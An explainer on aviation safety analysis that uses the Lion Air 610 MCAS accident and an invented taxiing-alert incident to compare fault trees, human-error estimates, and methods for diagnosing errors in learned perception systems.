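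An engineer in Denpasar installed the sensor the day before the accident to fix a recurring fault in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The installation test should have caught the sensor's error. A sensor deliberately set 33 degrees off failed the test when Boeing and US investigators later repeated it. The engineer said the result was satisfactory but had not recorded the values, and the photographs offered as evidence showed another aircraft. KNKT could not determine whether the engineer had done the test properly.

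When the angle of attack was high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS was a single-channel design that used only one of them on any flight. Boeing had also not properly enabled an alert that would have warned the crew when the two sensors disagreed.

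### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's functional hazard assessment classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". This rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, hold the nose up with the control column, and then use the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back.

The certification process requires a fault tree only for hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, so Boeing did not draw one for this event. The assumption about the crew had lowered the event's severity class, so Boeing did not have to do an analysis that might have exposed the assumption.

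Boeing had also raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. According to KNKT, the simulator tests never covered the full 2.5 degrees. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept its classification the same. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but according to both, no test combined a false sensor reading with the other alerts it would set off.

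The assumptions compare with what happened as follows:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots quickly trim away the force on the column | The captain of Flight 610 pulled back within 2 seconds, but used the trim switches only after about 10 seconds the first time and 8 the second |
| Pilots can hold the nose up with the column alone | The force reached 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75 |
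| Repeated activations are no worse than one | Each incomplete correction left the stabiliser further nose-down, and two uncorrected activations were enough to reach its limit |
| Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure | The crew of Flight 610 never did |

### Confusion and surprise in the cockpit

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They found the remedy, switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.

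The pilots pulled on the column within two or three seconds, as pilots do when the nose drops. They took much longer to work out why it was dropping, and the safety assessment had made little allowance for that. Surprise affects diagnosis more than reflexes, so an analyst should give "the crew reacts" and "the crew finds the cause" separate events and times.

*Mode confusion* occurs when people believe the automation is doing one thing while it is doing another. The captain of the earlier flight reported that the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, was "running to the wrong direction". The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, so the captain attributed its behaviour to the most similar system that pilots knew about.

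Familiar actions also did not always have their usual effects. Pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser from trimming nose-down, but not while MCAS is operating. The NTSB reports that the crew of Flight 610 extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from operating. They then retracted the flaps, probably without knowing that extending them had kept MCAS off, and more than 20 nose-down movements followed in the next six minutes.

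The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude to find out which altimeter was right. The controller answered 900 feet, while the two displays showed 790 and 1,040. This check was weaker than it seemed, because controllers' displays normally show the altitude that the aircraft itself transmits. The same conversation with a controller can also serve as a barrier and add to the crew's workload. KNKT lists the many radio exchanges with controllers among the distractions that the crew could not manage.

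### The tree that Boeing did not draw

A simplified tree for the accident might look like this:

- The crew loses control after repeated nose-down movements (AND)
  - MCAS receives an angle that is falsely high
    - L1: the sensor in use reads too high
  - The crew does not stop or fully correct the movements (OR)
    - L2: alerts and noise hide the cause (L1 again)
    - L3: the crew does not know that MCAS exists
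    - L4: the pilot flying trims too little

L1 is on both sides of the AND gate, as low sun is in the braking system's tree. The false angle activated MCAS, and it also set off the stick shaker and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The shaker was loud enough that the crew may not have heard the trim wheel turning, one of the cues Boeing expected them to notice.

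KNKT estimates that the 737 MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours, or a million sensor hours, with one failure, so a false angle would occur about once in a million hours. The objective for a catastrophic failure condition is at most one in a billion hours. To meet it, the design had to rely on crews to contain the fault in all but roughly one of every 1,000 cases.

MCAS is known to have acted on a false angle on three flights: the two Lion Air flights and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 with 157 people on board. The crews lost control on two of them. If crews failed only once in 1,000 times, the chance of two or more losses in three flights would be about 3 in a million. A rate based on a single sensor failure is very uncertain, and there may have been unreported activations, but even a large error in these figures would not make the 1-in-1,000 assumption plausible.

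### Estimating how often people fail

Several methods estimate the probability of human error. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, trace them back to a 1983 technique for nuclear power plants. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is another early method, which the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol adapted for controllers in 2007.

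HEART starts with a base probability *P*₀ for a type of task. The analyst then identifies conditions that make errors more likely, such as a shortage of time. Each condition has a multiplier *m*, and the analyst judges what share *a* of its full effect applies:

*P* = *P*₀ × [(*m* − 1) × *a* + 1], with one bracket for each condition

Suppose the base error probability is 0.003 and a shortage of time has a multiplier of 11. If the analyst judges that 40 per cent of the effect applies, the multiplier becomes 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1) = 5 and the error probability is 0.015. An analyst who chose 80 per cent would get 0.027. Both judgements might be reasonable, and the calculation uses no flight data at that step.

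Jafarli and Al-Douri apply a newer method, Phoenix, to the Ethiopian accident. They divide the runaway-stabiliser procedure into five tasks and use fault trees to identify how the crew could fail at each. A network of causes beneath the fault trees links these failures to influences such as stress and training. The probability of operating the control column incorrectly rises from a base of 0.00029 to 0.0008 under high stress and with degraded attention.

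That is nearly three times the base figure but still less than 1 in 1,000. The highest probability is for trimming the stabiliser by hand, the last task in the procedure. On the accident flight, the aircraft was going so fast that air pressure made the trim wheel too stiff to turn. Counting this as a human failure seems odd, since the pilots tried to follow the procedure but were not strong enough.

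Sources disagree on whether these methods are good enough for certification. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but noted that certification did not require them. KNKT adds that safety assessments leave out the probability of human error, even though they often rely on the crew to contain a failure.

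Simulator trials could supply better data, but each crew can be surprised by the same fault only once. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail less than once in 1,000 times, a manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 crews without a failure. Testing about 30 crews without a failure would support a rate of 1 in 10 at the same confidence. It therefore seems prudent to give the crew little credit in the tree, and to redesign a system that needs more.

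### Whether "human error" is a cause

Some critics object that "human error" names an outcome without explaining it. A definition that the NTSB cites from an FAA handbook partly supports them. It describes pilot error as an action or decision by the pilot that caused or contributed to an accident, so whether an action was an error depends partly on what happened afterwards.

For example, the captain of the earlier Lion Air flight continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker active for 96 minutes and landed safely. Boeing had records of 30 flights with stick-shaker activations from 2001 to 2018, and five of those crews continued to their destinations. If one of those five flights had crashed, investigators might well have called the decision to continue an error.

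A fault tree can continue below a human error. "The pilot flying trims too little" can be an intermediate event with its own causes below it. The captain of Flight 610 had kept the aircraft under control by trimming, then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed less. The manuals left out the system that both pilots were trimming against. By including these facts in the tree, analysts can identify changes to the handover procedure or the manuals instead of only calling for better pilots.

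Some human errors work well as basic events in a fault tree. A technician either sets a switch correctly or doesn't, and a repair shop can count the mistakes and write an instruction to prevent them. Leaving such events out because they involve people would make the tree worse.

Explaining away everything the crew did would also be wrong. KNKT's nine contributing factors include MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the incorrect assumptions about pilots, but also weaknesses in the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication that trainers had noticed before. The objection is right about trees that end in "human error", but much weaker against trees that use the term as a heading for causes that someone can test or change.

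The NTSB examined the assumptions rather than the pilots, and so avoided the question of blame. In a statement issued with its recommendations, then-chairman Robert Sumwalt pointed to a gap between those assumptions and what happens when pilots face several alarms at once.

### What regulators and pilots ask for

The United States has since written part of this lesson into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, manufacturers of new airliners must base their assumptions about pilots' response times on test data, analysis or other technical validation. The requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues the accompanying regulations.

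Congress also required changes to the 737 MAX itself. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes two of them, a synthetic angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings. Operators will have three years to fit them once the FAA approves the 737-10, which it had not yet done in December 2025. The shut-off should make diagnosis easier when a warning is false, but the fault tree needs a new event for it because a crew could silence a true warning by mistake.

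In Europe, EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes already require equipment to behave predictably and to help crews manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect. The agency's concept paper on AI adds requirements for learned components. Applicants must consider what explanation the user needs and when, and must tell the user about unsafe operating conditions. They must also design the system to reduce user errors and to tolerate those that still occur.

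How useful an explanation is depends on the time available. A controller choosing a landing sequence may have a minute to read why the system prefers one aircraft. A pilot with three seconds to react to a No Entry alert has no time to read a list of reasons, and displaying one could delay the braking. Knowing before taxiing that the system works poorly in low sun would help that pilot more.

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), argues for firmer limits, under which AI would only offer options. Pilots should see how the system selected the options and its level of confidence in them, choose for themselves, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. The associations reject "black box" systems in safety roles and want *calibrated trust*,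 meaning trust that matches what a system can do.

Calibrated trust is a sensible aim, and the barrier example shows what happens without it. The other demands are harder to apply to alerts. A No Entry warning does not offer options, and a strict ban on systems whose decisions nobody can trace would rule out most neural networks, including the sign detector. Giving the pilot the final say also makes safety depend more on the pilot noticing false readings, and pilots are less likely to notice them as they become rarer.

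ECA and IFALPA also ask for a reliable way to reconstruct what a system showed its operator at any moment. Without this record, an investigator cannot tell whether a crew ignored an alert or never received one.

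## Tracing one observed false reading to its cause

A fault tree drawn during design lists the causes that could produce a false reading. Once a false reading has happened, an investigator has to find out which of those causes produced it. In an invented incident with the emergency braking system, an aircraft taxis at 30 knots towards a No Entry sign with a low sun behind it. The crew hears no alert and passes the sign before a controller stops them. That evening a technician runs the self-tests, and they all pass.

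The investigator can work through seven steps:

1. Preserve the recorded inputs and outputs, the software version and the record of what the crew did.
2. Classify the false reading.
3. Replay the recorded input through the same model.
4. Test the rest of the chain, element by element.
5. Compare the input with the operational design domain and the training data.
6. Change one factor at a time and replay again.
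7. Establish what the crew or controller saw and did.

The investigator should first preserve the evidence by photographing the lens before anyone touches it and keeping an exact copy of the model, the pre-processing and the confirmation logic. Wiping the lens removes any dirt that was on it, and a software update can overwrite the model that made the error.

To classify the reading, the investigator needs to know what was there. A pilot who sees nothing after a traffic alert may call it a false alarm, even if the detector found a balloon that the pilot overlooked. In the taxiing incident, the sign is still standing, both systems were running, and the log contains no alert at any distance. This is a missed detection by the system as a whole, but the network itself may have detected the sign.

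### What a replay rules out

Because the network is frozen, the investigator can feed it the recorded images and watch it make the same decisions. A network that kept learning in service would have changed since the flight, and the investigator could not replay its decisions unless the recorder had saved every version. EASA's proposed rules avoid this problem for now by barring adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

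| Network in flight | Network on replay | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the sign | Misses it again | A passing hardware or timing fault is very unlikely. Suspect the network or its input |
| Missed the sign | Detects it | The network can read these images. Look at timing, hardware or transmission |
| Detected the sign | Detects it | The network worked. The fault lies between the network and the crew |
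| Detected the sign | Misses it | The replay does not reproduce the flight. Check the software version and the recorded images |

During the flight, the network found the sign in four of the twelve images, and it found the sign in the same four when the images were replayed. A transient processor fault could explain the in-flight result only if it happened to produce exactly the errors the network makes on its own.

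If the replay had detected the sign, the investigator would need to be more careful, because a replay can differ from the flight in unintended ways. Recorders often compress images, which alters the pixels slightly, and a laboratory computer may round numbers differently from the flight computer. Either can change the result when a score is close to the detection threshold. It is therefore worth replaying the images on both the aircraft's own computer and another unit of the same type. If only the aircraft's unit misses the sign, its memory may hold a damaged copy of the network. An intermittent fault may not show up even in a hundred replays.

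### Testing the rest of the chain

The same test works for the other elements. The investigator gives each one its recorded input, then checks whether the output is right and whether it matches the record. The confirmation logic received four detections and confirmed nothing, which is correct because it needs six. The investigator cannot rule out the pre-processing until someone checks that the prepared images show everything in the raw video.

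The investigator should keep looking after finding the first fault, because there may be a second one further along. To check, the investigator should feed six artificial detections into the logic and listen for the warning in the cockpit. If no warning sounds, the next crew would not have received one even if the network had been retrained.

An error in one element can also look like a fault in another. *SETA* (2026) describes a framework for locating faults in systems made of several models. It checks each model against rules about how its output should respond to changes in the input (for example, the model should find the same objects in a slightly brighter picture). It then measures how strongly each model's errors correlate with failures of the whole system. In tests with altered lighting and partly hidden objects, the framework found cases where errors in a track-localisation step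 caused wrong results from the object detector, so replacing the detector would not have fixed them. Because the method averages over many tests, it is better at suggesting where to look first than at establishing the cause of one incident.

### When there is nothing to replay

If the recorder had saved no images, the investigator would have to weigh the possible causes by probability, and could take the starting figures from the fault tree. When the causes are rare, each cut set's share of the top event's probability is roughly the probability that it caused the event, before the investigator considers any other evidence.

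The numbers here are purely illustrative. The investigator starts with 50 per cent for lighting that the training images did not cover, 25 per cent for a dirty lens and 25 per cent for a fault in the confirmation logic. Then a maintenance record turns up in which a technician, just after the flight, noted that the lens was clean. Such a note is likely (0.9) if the cause was lighting or logic. If the cause was dirt, it is unlikely (0.1), because the technician would have had to overlook the dirt. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and divides by the total:

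| Cause | Before | Likelihood of the note | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained lighting | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 64% |
| Dirty lens | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4% |
| Confirmation-logic fault | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 32% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.700 | 100% |

The note nearly rules out dirt, but lighting is still twice as likely as logic. To separate those two, the investigator needs evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose the recorder logged four detections. That count is likely with untrained lighting or a dirty lens (0.95 for each) but very unlikely if the network worked and only the logic failed (0.02, to allow for a mistake in the count). The probabilities become 94 per cent for lighting, 5 for dirt and 1 for logic. The probability of dirt rises slightly because a low count fits a dirty lens as well as it fits low sun.

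This calculation assumes that the miss had only one cause and that this cause is on the list. Either assumption can be wrong. For instance, a thin film of dirt scatters glare, so dirt and low sun may cause a miss together. An investigator can allow for an unlisted cause by giving it a starting probability of, say, 10 per cent. If that cause fits the clean lens as well as lighting does, and produces the low count half the time, its probability is still about 10 per cent at the end, and that of lighting is 85 per cent.

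In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) apply Bayes' rule to a camera on a simulated spacecraft near an asteroid, also assuming a single fault. The possible causes were a damaged lens, poor visibility and a scene that moved too fast. They simulated 30 scenarios for each cause to learn how it would affect six measurements, such as the number of landmarks the camera could find. Every method they compared identified a severe fault within 0.4 seconds, but only the method that turned the spacecraft towards the most informative views could identify a mild one.

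An investigator cannot repeat the incident but can choose tests on the same principle. Taxiing past the sign at noon would help to show whether the lighting or the confirmation logic caused the false reading, since broken logic would probably fail at noon too.

### Comparing conditions and changing them

The investigator next compares the images with the operational design domain. If low sun is outside that domain, the developers never promised that the network would work in it, and the investigation turns to why the system was still in use. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, the agency treats the domain as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. The comparison can show whether the network should have read the images correctly, but it cannot explain why the network failed.

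If low sun is within the domain, the investigator counts the training images with the sun at a similar height and direction. Finding hardly any suggests a possible cause, but *CARE* (2026), which deals with errors by AI customer-service agents, warns that a lack of similar training examples does not by itself explain a mistake. It recommends controlled replays that vary the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If these don't isolate the cause, the diagnosis stays "unknown" or lists several causes. This keeps developers from training a model to work around a broken tool.

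For the braking system, the investigator could film the same approach in softer light, or edit the glare out of the recorded images. Filming gives better evidence, because an edited image may itself be unlike anything the network has seen. Suppose the sign was also faded. Testing the two conditions separately and together shows which gate joins them:

| What restores the detection | What it means | Gate |
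|---|---|---|
| Softer light alone, but not fresh paint alone | Low sun caused the miss | None |
| Either change alone | The miss needed both conditions | AND |
| Only both changes together | Each condition was enough to cause the miss | OR |

If both conditions were necessary for the miss, an investigator who tested only softer light would attribute the miss to the sun and not learn that paint would also have solved the problem.

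### What the crew saw and did

The investigator cannot tell from the system's log what the pilots noticed, and has to establish whether any warning sounded, what else was happening in the cockpit, and when the crew could first have made out the sign. If an alert did sound in good time, the detection was not missing, and the investigator has to find out why nobody acted on it. On Lion Air 610, the noise of one warning may have masked a cue that the crew needed.

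*CARE* suggests identifying the decision point where a model went wrong and giving only guidance it could have followed with the information it had then. The same standard is fair to pilots, because the crew was looking through a windscreen full of glare and didn't have the investigator's photograph, which is centered on the sign.

### Which pixels mattered

Replays can establish *that* the network misses signs in low sun. Explaining why means looking inside the model, where the methods are less dependable.

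A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the network's output. Software calculates how much the score for "sign" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels accordingly. A map that highlights the glare beside the sign would support the low-sun explanation. EASA gives saliency maps as one example of how to explain a single output. Another example is local approximation, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image.

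The agency calls these examples illustrative. A saliency map is fairly weak evidence. It measures the effect of tiny changes, so it can overlook a large patch of glare if changing any single pixel would not undo the glare's effect. The investigator can check the map by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers and drawing it again. If the map looks much the same, it reflects the outlines in the picture and is little evidence of what the network learned. The investigator can also cover the highlighted area and replay the image, although a covered image is unnatural too.

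### Which training images mattered

*Training data attribution* looks for the training examples behind an output. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines the goal as predicting how a trained model would change if some examples were missing, without retraining it. The direct method would be to leave out one image, retrain, check whether the error persists, and repeat this for every image. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible. Each single-condition runway alignment network learned from about 45,000 images, so at one hour per training run, testing every image would take about five years.

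*Influence functions* estimate the answer from the finished network:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training image, *q* is the image that the network misread, and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters, which determines how far those parameters would shift if *z* counted for less. The result is positive if removing *z* would raise the loss on *q*, which means *z* was helpful, and negative if *z* was harmful. An investigator would start with the most harmful images, which might be low-sun pictures wrongly labelled "no sign".

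The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do. For large models, *H* is also too big to invert, so researchers use approximations.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small language models. They removed all the sentences with a certain grammatical feature, or all those supporting certain facts, from the training text and trained a second model on the rest. They then kept the test questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, because the removed sentences probably made the difference. A good method should rank those sentences highly for those questions.

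The results depended heavily on which feature the researchers were looking for. In the largest models, up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right feature when it was a construction like "there are few cars". The best figure was 35 per cent for facts and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". A plain text search that ranks sentences by shared words found the reflexives perfectly.

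Many of the other top-ranked sentences were only indirectly related to the question. For one model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. An investigator might similarly get pictures of signs and pictures of low sun, but few of signs against a low sun.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that published comparisons conflict, with simple text matching doing better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Searching for similar-looking training images first therefore seems sensible, since it takes little computation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate how leaving out a training sample would change a robot's performance. Robot control is closer to aviation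 than grammar is, but the method would still need to be tested on a sign detector.

A more basic problem in a case like the low-sun incident is that influence functions can rank only images in the training set. If the set contains no images of signs against a low sun, the ranking won't show that they are missing.

### Retraining with images added or removed

To test a suspected gap, developers have to fill it and retrain the network. Two networks trained on the same images can still differ, because training starts from random parameters and uses the images in random order. *LoRIF* (2026) describes how to control for this in an experiment with a small language model. The runs with and without an example start from the same parameters and use the same data order. The researchers delete the example from its batch without moving the others, and average the results over many random starts.

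For the braking system, developers could train ten pairs of networks. In each pair, one network gets 1,000 extra low-sun images and the other 1,000 extra images in ordinary light. If most of the low-sun networks confirm the sign on new low-sun approaches and most of the others don't, the missing images were very probably the cause. If both kinds improve equally, more data of any sort would have helped. If neither improves, the cause is more likely to be the design, such as an image resolution too low to separate the sign from the glare.

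Removing images gives less clear results. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported facts, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-documented facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The model could probably infer or guess many of the answers from what remained. Suspect images may therefore have contributed to an error even if it persists after they are removed.

### What was intractable in 2021

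In a 2021 white paper, Delseny and colleagues tried to trace faults in the opposite direction. They went through developers' choices, such as initial parameter values, and tried to work out how a bad choice would affect the safety of the finished system. This proved "intractable in practice" because training is so opaque and complex. They instead studied how each choice affects intermediate properties, such as robustness.

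Most of the progress since then has come from starting with an observed error and working back to its cause. Explaining one error on one image is a much smaller problem than predicting how a design choice will affect every possible image. Researchers have also extended influence functions to models with billions of parameters and begun to check the results against controlled retraining. The 2021 finding still seems to hold for predicting errors from design choices. Nobody can calculate from a loss function how many signs a crew will miss, so developers have to train the network and count the misses.

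### What the aircraft has to record

None of this works without data from the flight. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to provide a way to record and retrieve what is necessary to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. It distinguishes three uses:

| Use | Who needs the data | Crash-protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use in daily operation | The operator | Not required |
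| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant, usually the developer | Not required |
| Accident or incident investigation | Official investigators | Required if the system is airborne |

Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when communication between the system and its user failed. That can require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. For monitoring in service, the record should also include the results of the system's own checks on its inputs, outputs and confidence. Recording must start no later than the system does and continue for as long as it runs.

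Storing every camera image for replay takes a lot of space. The braking system processes ten images per second. If each is 512 by 512 pixels in colour, at one byte per colour value, 20 minutes of taxiing produces about 9.4 gigabytes. Compression that discards detail would save space but make the replay less trustworthy. A designer could instead keep full images only when the aircraft is near a known sign, but would then have less evidence about false alarms elsewhere.

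Investigators also have to be able to read the data. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU) had difficulty handling raw flight-recorder data in one investigation. According to AAIU (2025), amended EASA guidance for large helicopters has addressed the problem since June 2021. For learned components, EASA likewise asks for the tools and documents needed to convert the recordings into a form people can analyse. To make a replay possible, the manufacturer also has to keep every released version of the network, with its software and a working flight computer, for as long as aircraft fly with it.

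### Finding errors in service

An investigation usually starts when somebody notices a problem. A missed detection is easy to overlook because the crew normally sees the sign and stops, so nobody learns that the alert was missing. EASA expects applicants to process data from everyday flights to find deviations from expected behaviour, including inputs that drift away from the assumptions behind the operational design domain. In a paper for regulators, EASA also suggests asking how an applicant will detect incidents and such drift after deployment.

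To find missed detections, the applicant needs an independent record of what the system should have reported. For No Entry signs, software could compare each aircraft's position with a map of the airport and flag every sign that the aircraft approached but the system did not confirm.

These flags would also help explain a single incident. If ten other aircraft missed the same sign at sunset that month, a dirty lens on one aircraft is unlikely to be the cause. But if one aircraft misses signs all over the airport in every kind of light while the rest of the fleet detects them, the problem is probably its camera.

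### Repairing and drafting trees automatically

Sometimes the cause is missing from the tree. Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *Safety + AI*, propose software that looks for such gaps while a system is running. A learned model draws a boundary around the system's normal data and treats anything outside as an anomaly. The software then searches the fault tree for an event that would explain the anomaly. If it finds one, it informs the operator. Otherwise it recommends a response, which may be to repair the tree. The researchers demonstrated the idea on a hypothetical aircraft fuel system.

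The method probably suits leaks and blocked valves better than missed signs. When a network misses a sign, the camera, the processor and the messages between them can all look normal, so there may be no anomaly to explain. Flags from the airport map could trigger the analysis instead.

Gheraibia and colleagues also point out that a wrong gate can greatly distort the calculated probability. If three independent events each have a probability of 0.01, an AND gate gives one in a million and an OR gate gives about 3 in 100. Even a few weeks of operating data could reveal an error that large.

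Language models might help draft or extend fault trees. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) includes 50 fault trees built from real troubleshooting cases on Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 aircraft. Language models were given the upper levels of each tree and asked for the next one, and people graded the answers as full, partial or no match. On the benchmark's multiple-choice maintenance questions, the models scored between 60 and 70 per cent. Those models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) also tests how well language models track malfunctions with fault trees. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) uses language models with document retrieval to build a related kind of diagnostic model.

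The aircraft cases in *CAMB* involve types with decades of manuals and repair records, but a new learned component has no such history. Including a false cause in a draft does little harm, since an inspection or a replay will rule it out, but omitting a real one is more dangerous because nobody will test for it. Before relying on such a tool, a manufacturer could try it on systems with known faults and count how many the draft omits.

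## Other methods of finding causes, compared with the fault tree

An analyst who draws a fault tree assumes that each event either happens or doesn't, that the tree includes all the possible causes, and that they combine through simple logic such as AND and OR. Equipment failures usually fit these assumptions, but many false readings do not.

### Where the assumptions fail

In gradual drift, nothing fails at a particular moment. Suppose the sign detector reports a sign when its score exceeds 0.5, and a clean sign in good light scores 0.9. Haze, faded paint and a slightly turned camera each lower the score by 0.15. Any two of them leave it at 0.6, but all three bring it down to 0.45, and the detector misses the sign. If the analyst counted a condition as a fault only when it was bad enough to hide a sign by itself, all three would count as normal and the fault tree would show no cause for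 the miss.

A fault tree's list of causes is hard to complete when errors can occur without a broken part. The tree can include "the network misses the sign", but an analyst can't divide that event further without knowing which conditions make a miss more likely. For example, the network might miss signs that have a yellow fuel truck behind them, a condition few analysts would think to include.

A fault tree can't represent feedback between the crew and the automation, because its gates run in one direction. Suppose a crew has come to rely on the No Entry alert and taxis at 35 knots, above the 30 that the design assumes. The crew now needs about 81 metres to react and brake, and the network can detect the sign from at most 85 metres. That leaves time for two images, but the system needs six detections to confirm the sign. The alert comes too late even though the network reads every image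 correctly. The tree can include "the aircraft taxis too fast", but it can't show that the alert's good record made this more likely.

Some extended fault trees have gates that depend on the order of events. These trees help with sequences, but the analyst still has to know which events to include.

### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a problem of control rather than a chain of failures. Nancy Leveson has been developing it since 2004 to find causes that include software design errors and unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and then works out how each could come about.

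In the braking system, one control action is the alert to the crew. It can be unsafe in four ways:

| Control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The aircraft approaches a No Entry sign and the crew gets no alert |
| Given when it causes a hazard | A false alert makes the crew brake hard with another aircraft close behind |
| Given too early or too late | The alert comes 40 metres from the sign |
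| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert stops after a second, and the crew takes it for a false alarm |

For the missing alert, the analyst asks why the braking controller would act as if no alert were due. The controller receives only confirmations, so its input is the same whether the taxiway is open or glare hides the sign. The crew hears nothing in either case. The design lacks feedback about whether the camera's view is clear, which a "sign detection unavailable" message would provide. A fault tree could list glare as a cause without leading the analyst to add this message.

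*Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (2024) applies STPA to drones that use cameras to take off and land vertically, where low light, hidden objects and sensor noise can degrade the view. But ordinary STPA, like a fault tree, can stop at "the network gives a wrong output". Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore propose DeepSTPA in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. DeepSTPA adds data collection and model training to the control diagram and examines the network layer by layer.

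### Performance insufficiencies and what triggers them

Car engineers encountered errors without faults earlier than most. According to Delseny and colleagues, it became clear during the 2016–2018 revision of the car safety standard ISO 26262 that an approach based on failures needed a second one beside it. This led to ISO 21448, which covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF).

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out the standard's main terms. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a performance insufficiency. It may do no harm until a *triggering condition* occurs, meaning a specific circumstance in which it produces hazardous behaviour. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, turns this into a chain of causes, which fits the incident in which the network found the sign in only four of twelve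 images:

| Link in the chain | Missed No Entry sign | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the data or design cause an insufficiency | The training images hardly cover low sun | Add such images and retrain |
| A triggering condition exposes it | The sun is low behind the sign | Exclude low sun from the operational design domain |
| The model makes an error | The network misses the sign in eight images | Test the network on whole low-sun approaches |
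| Post-processing does not compensate | Four detections are too few for a confirmation | Tell the crew when glare makes detection unreliable |

An analyst could draw the same chain in a fault tree with an AND gate. The car standard adds ways to search for the entries. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies several of them to software that plans a vehicle's path. They include reviewing the requirements and operating scenarios, testing boundary values, and looking for conditions that affect several parts at once. For the sign detector, boundary values would include a sign 85 metres away and one at the edge of the image.

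These searches still depend largely on what the analysts can imagine. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee and Gansch, 2023) uses statistics to look for conditions that nobody has listed. The researchers model the known triggering conditions and test whether the model fits the observed performance. Experts then study the scenes that the test singles out and suggest new conditions, which the researchers add before testing again. If the model predicted 3 missed signs at noon and the fleet recorded 30, the experts would look through those images and might notice the fuel trucks.

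*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's learned pedestrian detector, notes that the SOTIF standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. A sticker put on a No Entry sign to fool the network would need a separate security analysis.

### Graded and dependent causes

Adee and Gansch's model is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is a variable and arrows run from causes to effects. It is different from a neural network. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. Values can be graded, so glare can be absent, mild or strong. One cause can have several effects.

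With invented numbers for the braking system:

| Glare | Share of approaches | No alert | Crew overlooks the sign | Both, as a share of all approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| Mild | 8% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00008 |
| Strong | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The aircraft passes the sign on about 5 approaches in 1,000, nearly all of them in strong glare. Multiplying the average rates for the alert and the crew as if they were independent would give 0.7 in 1,000.

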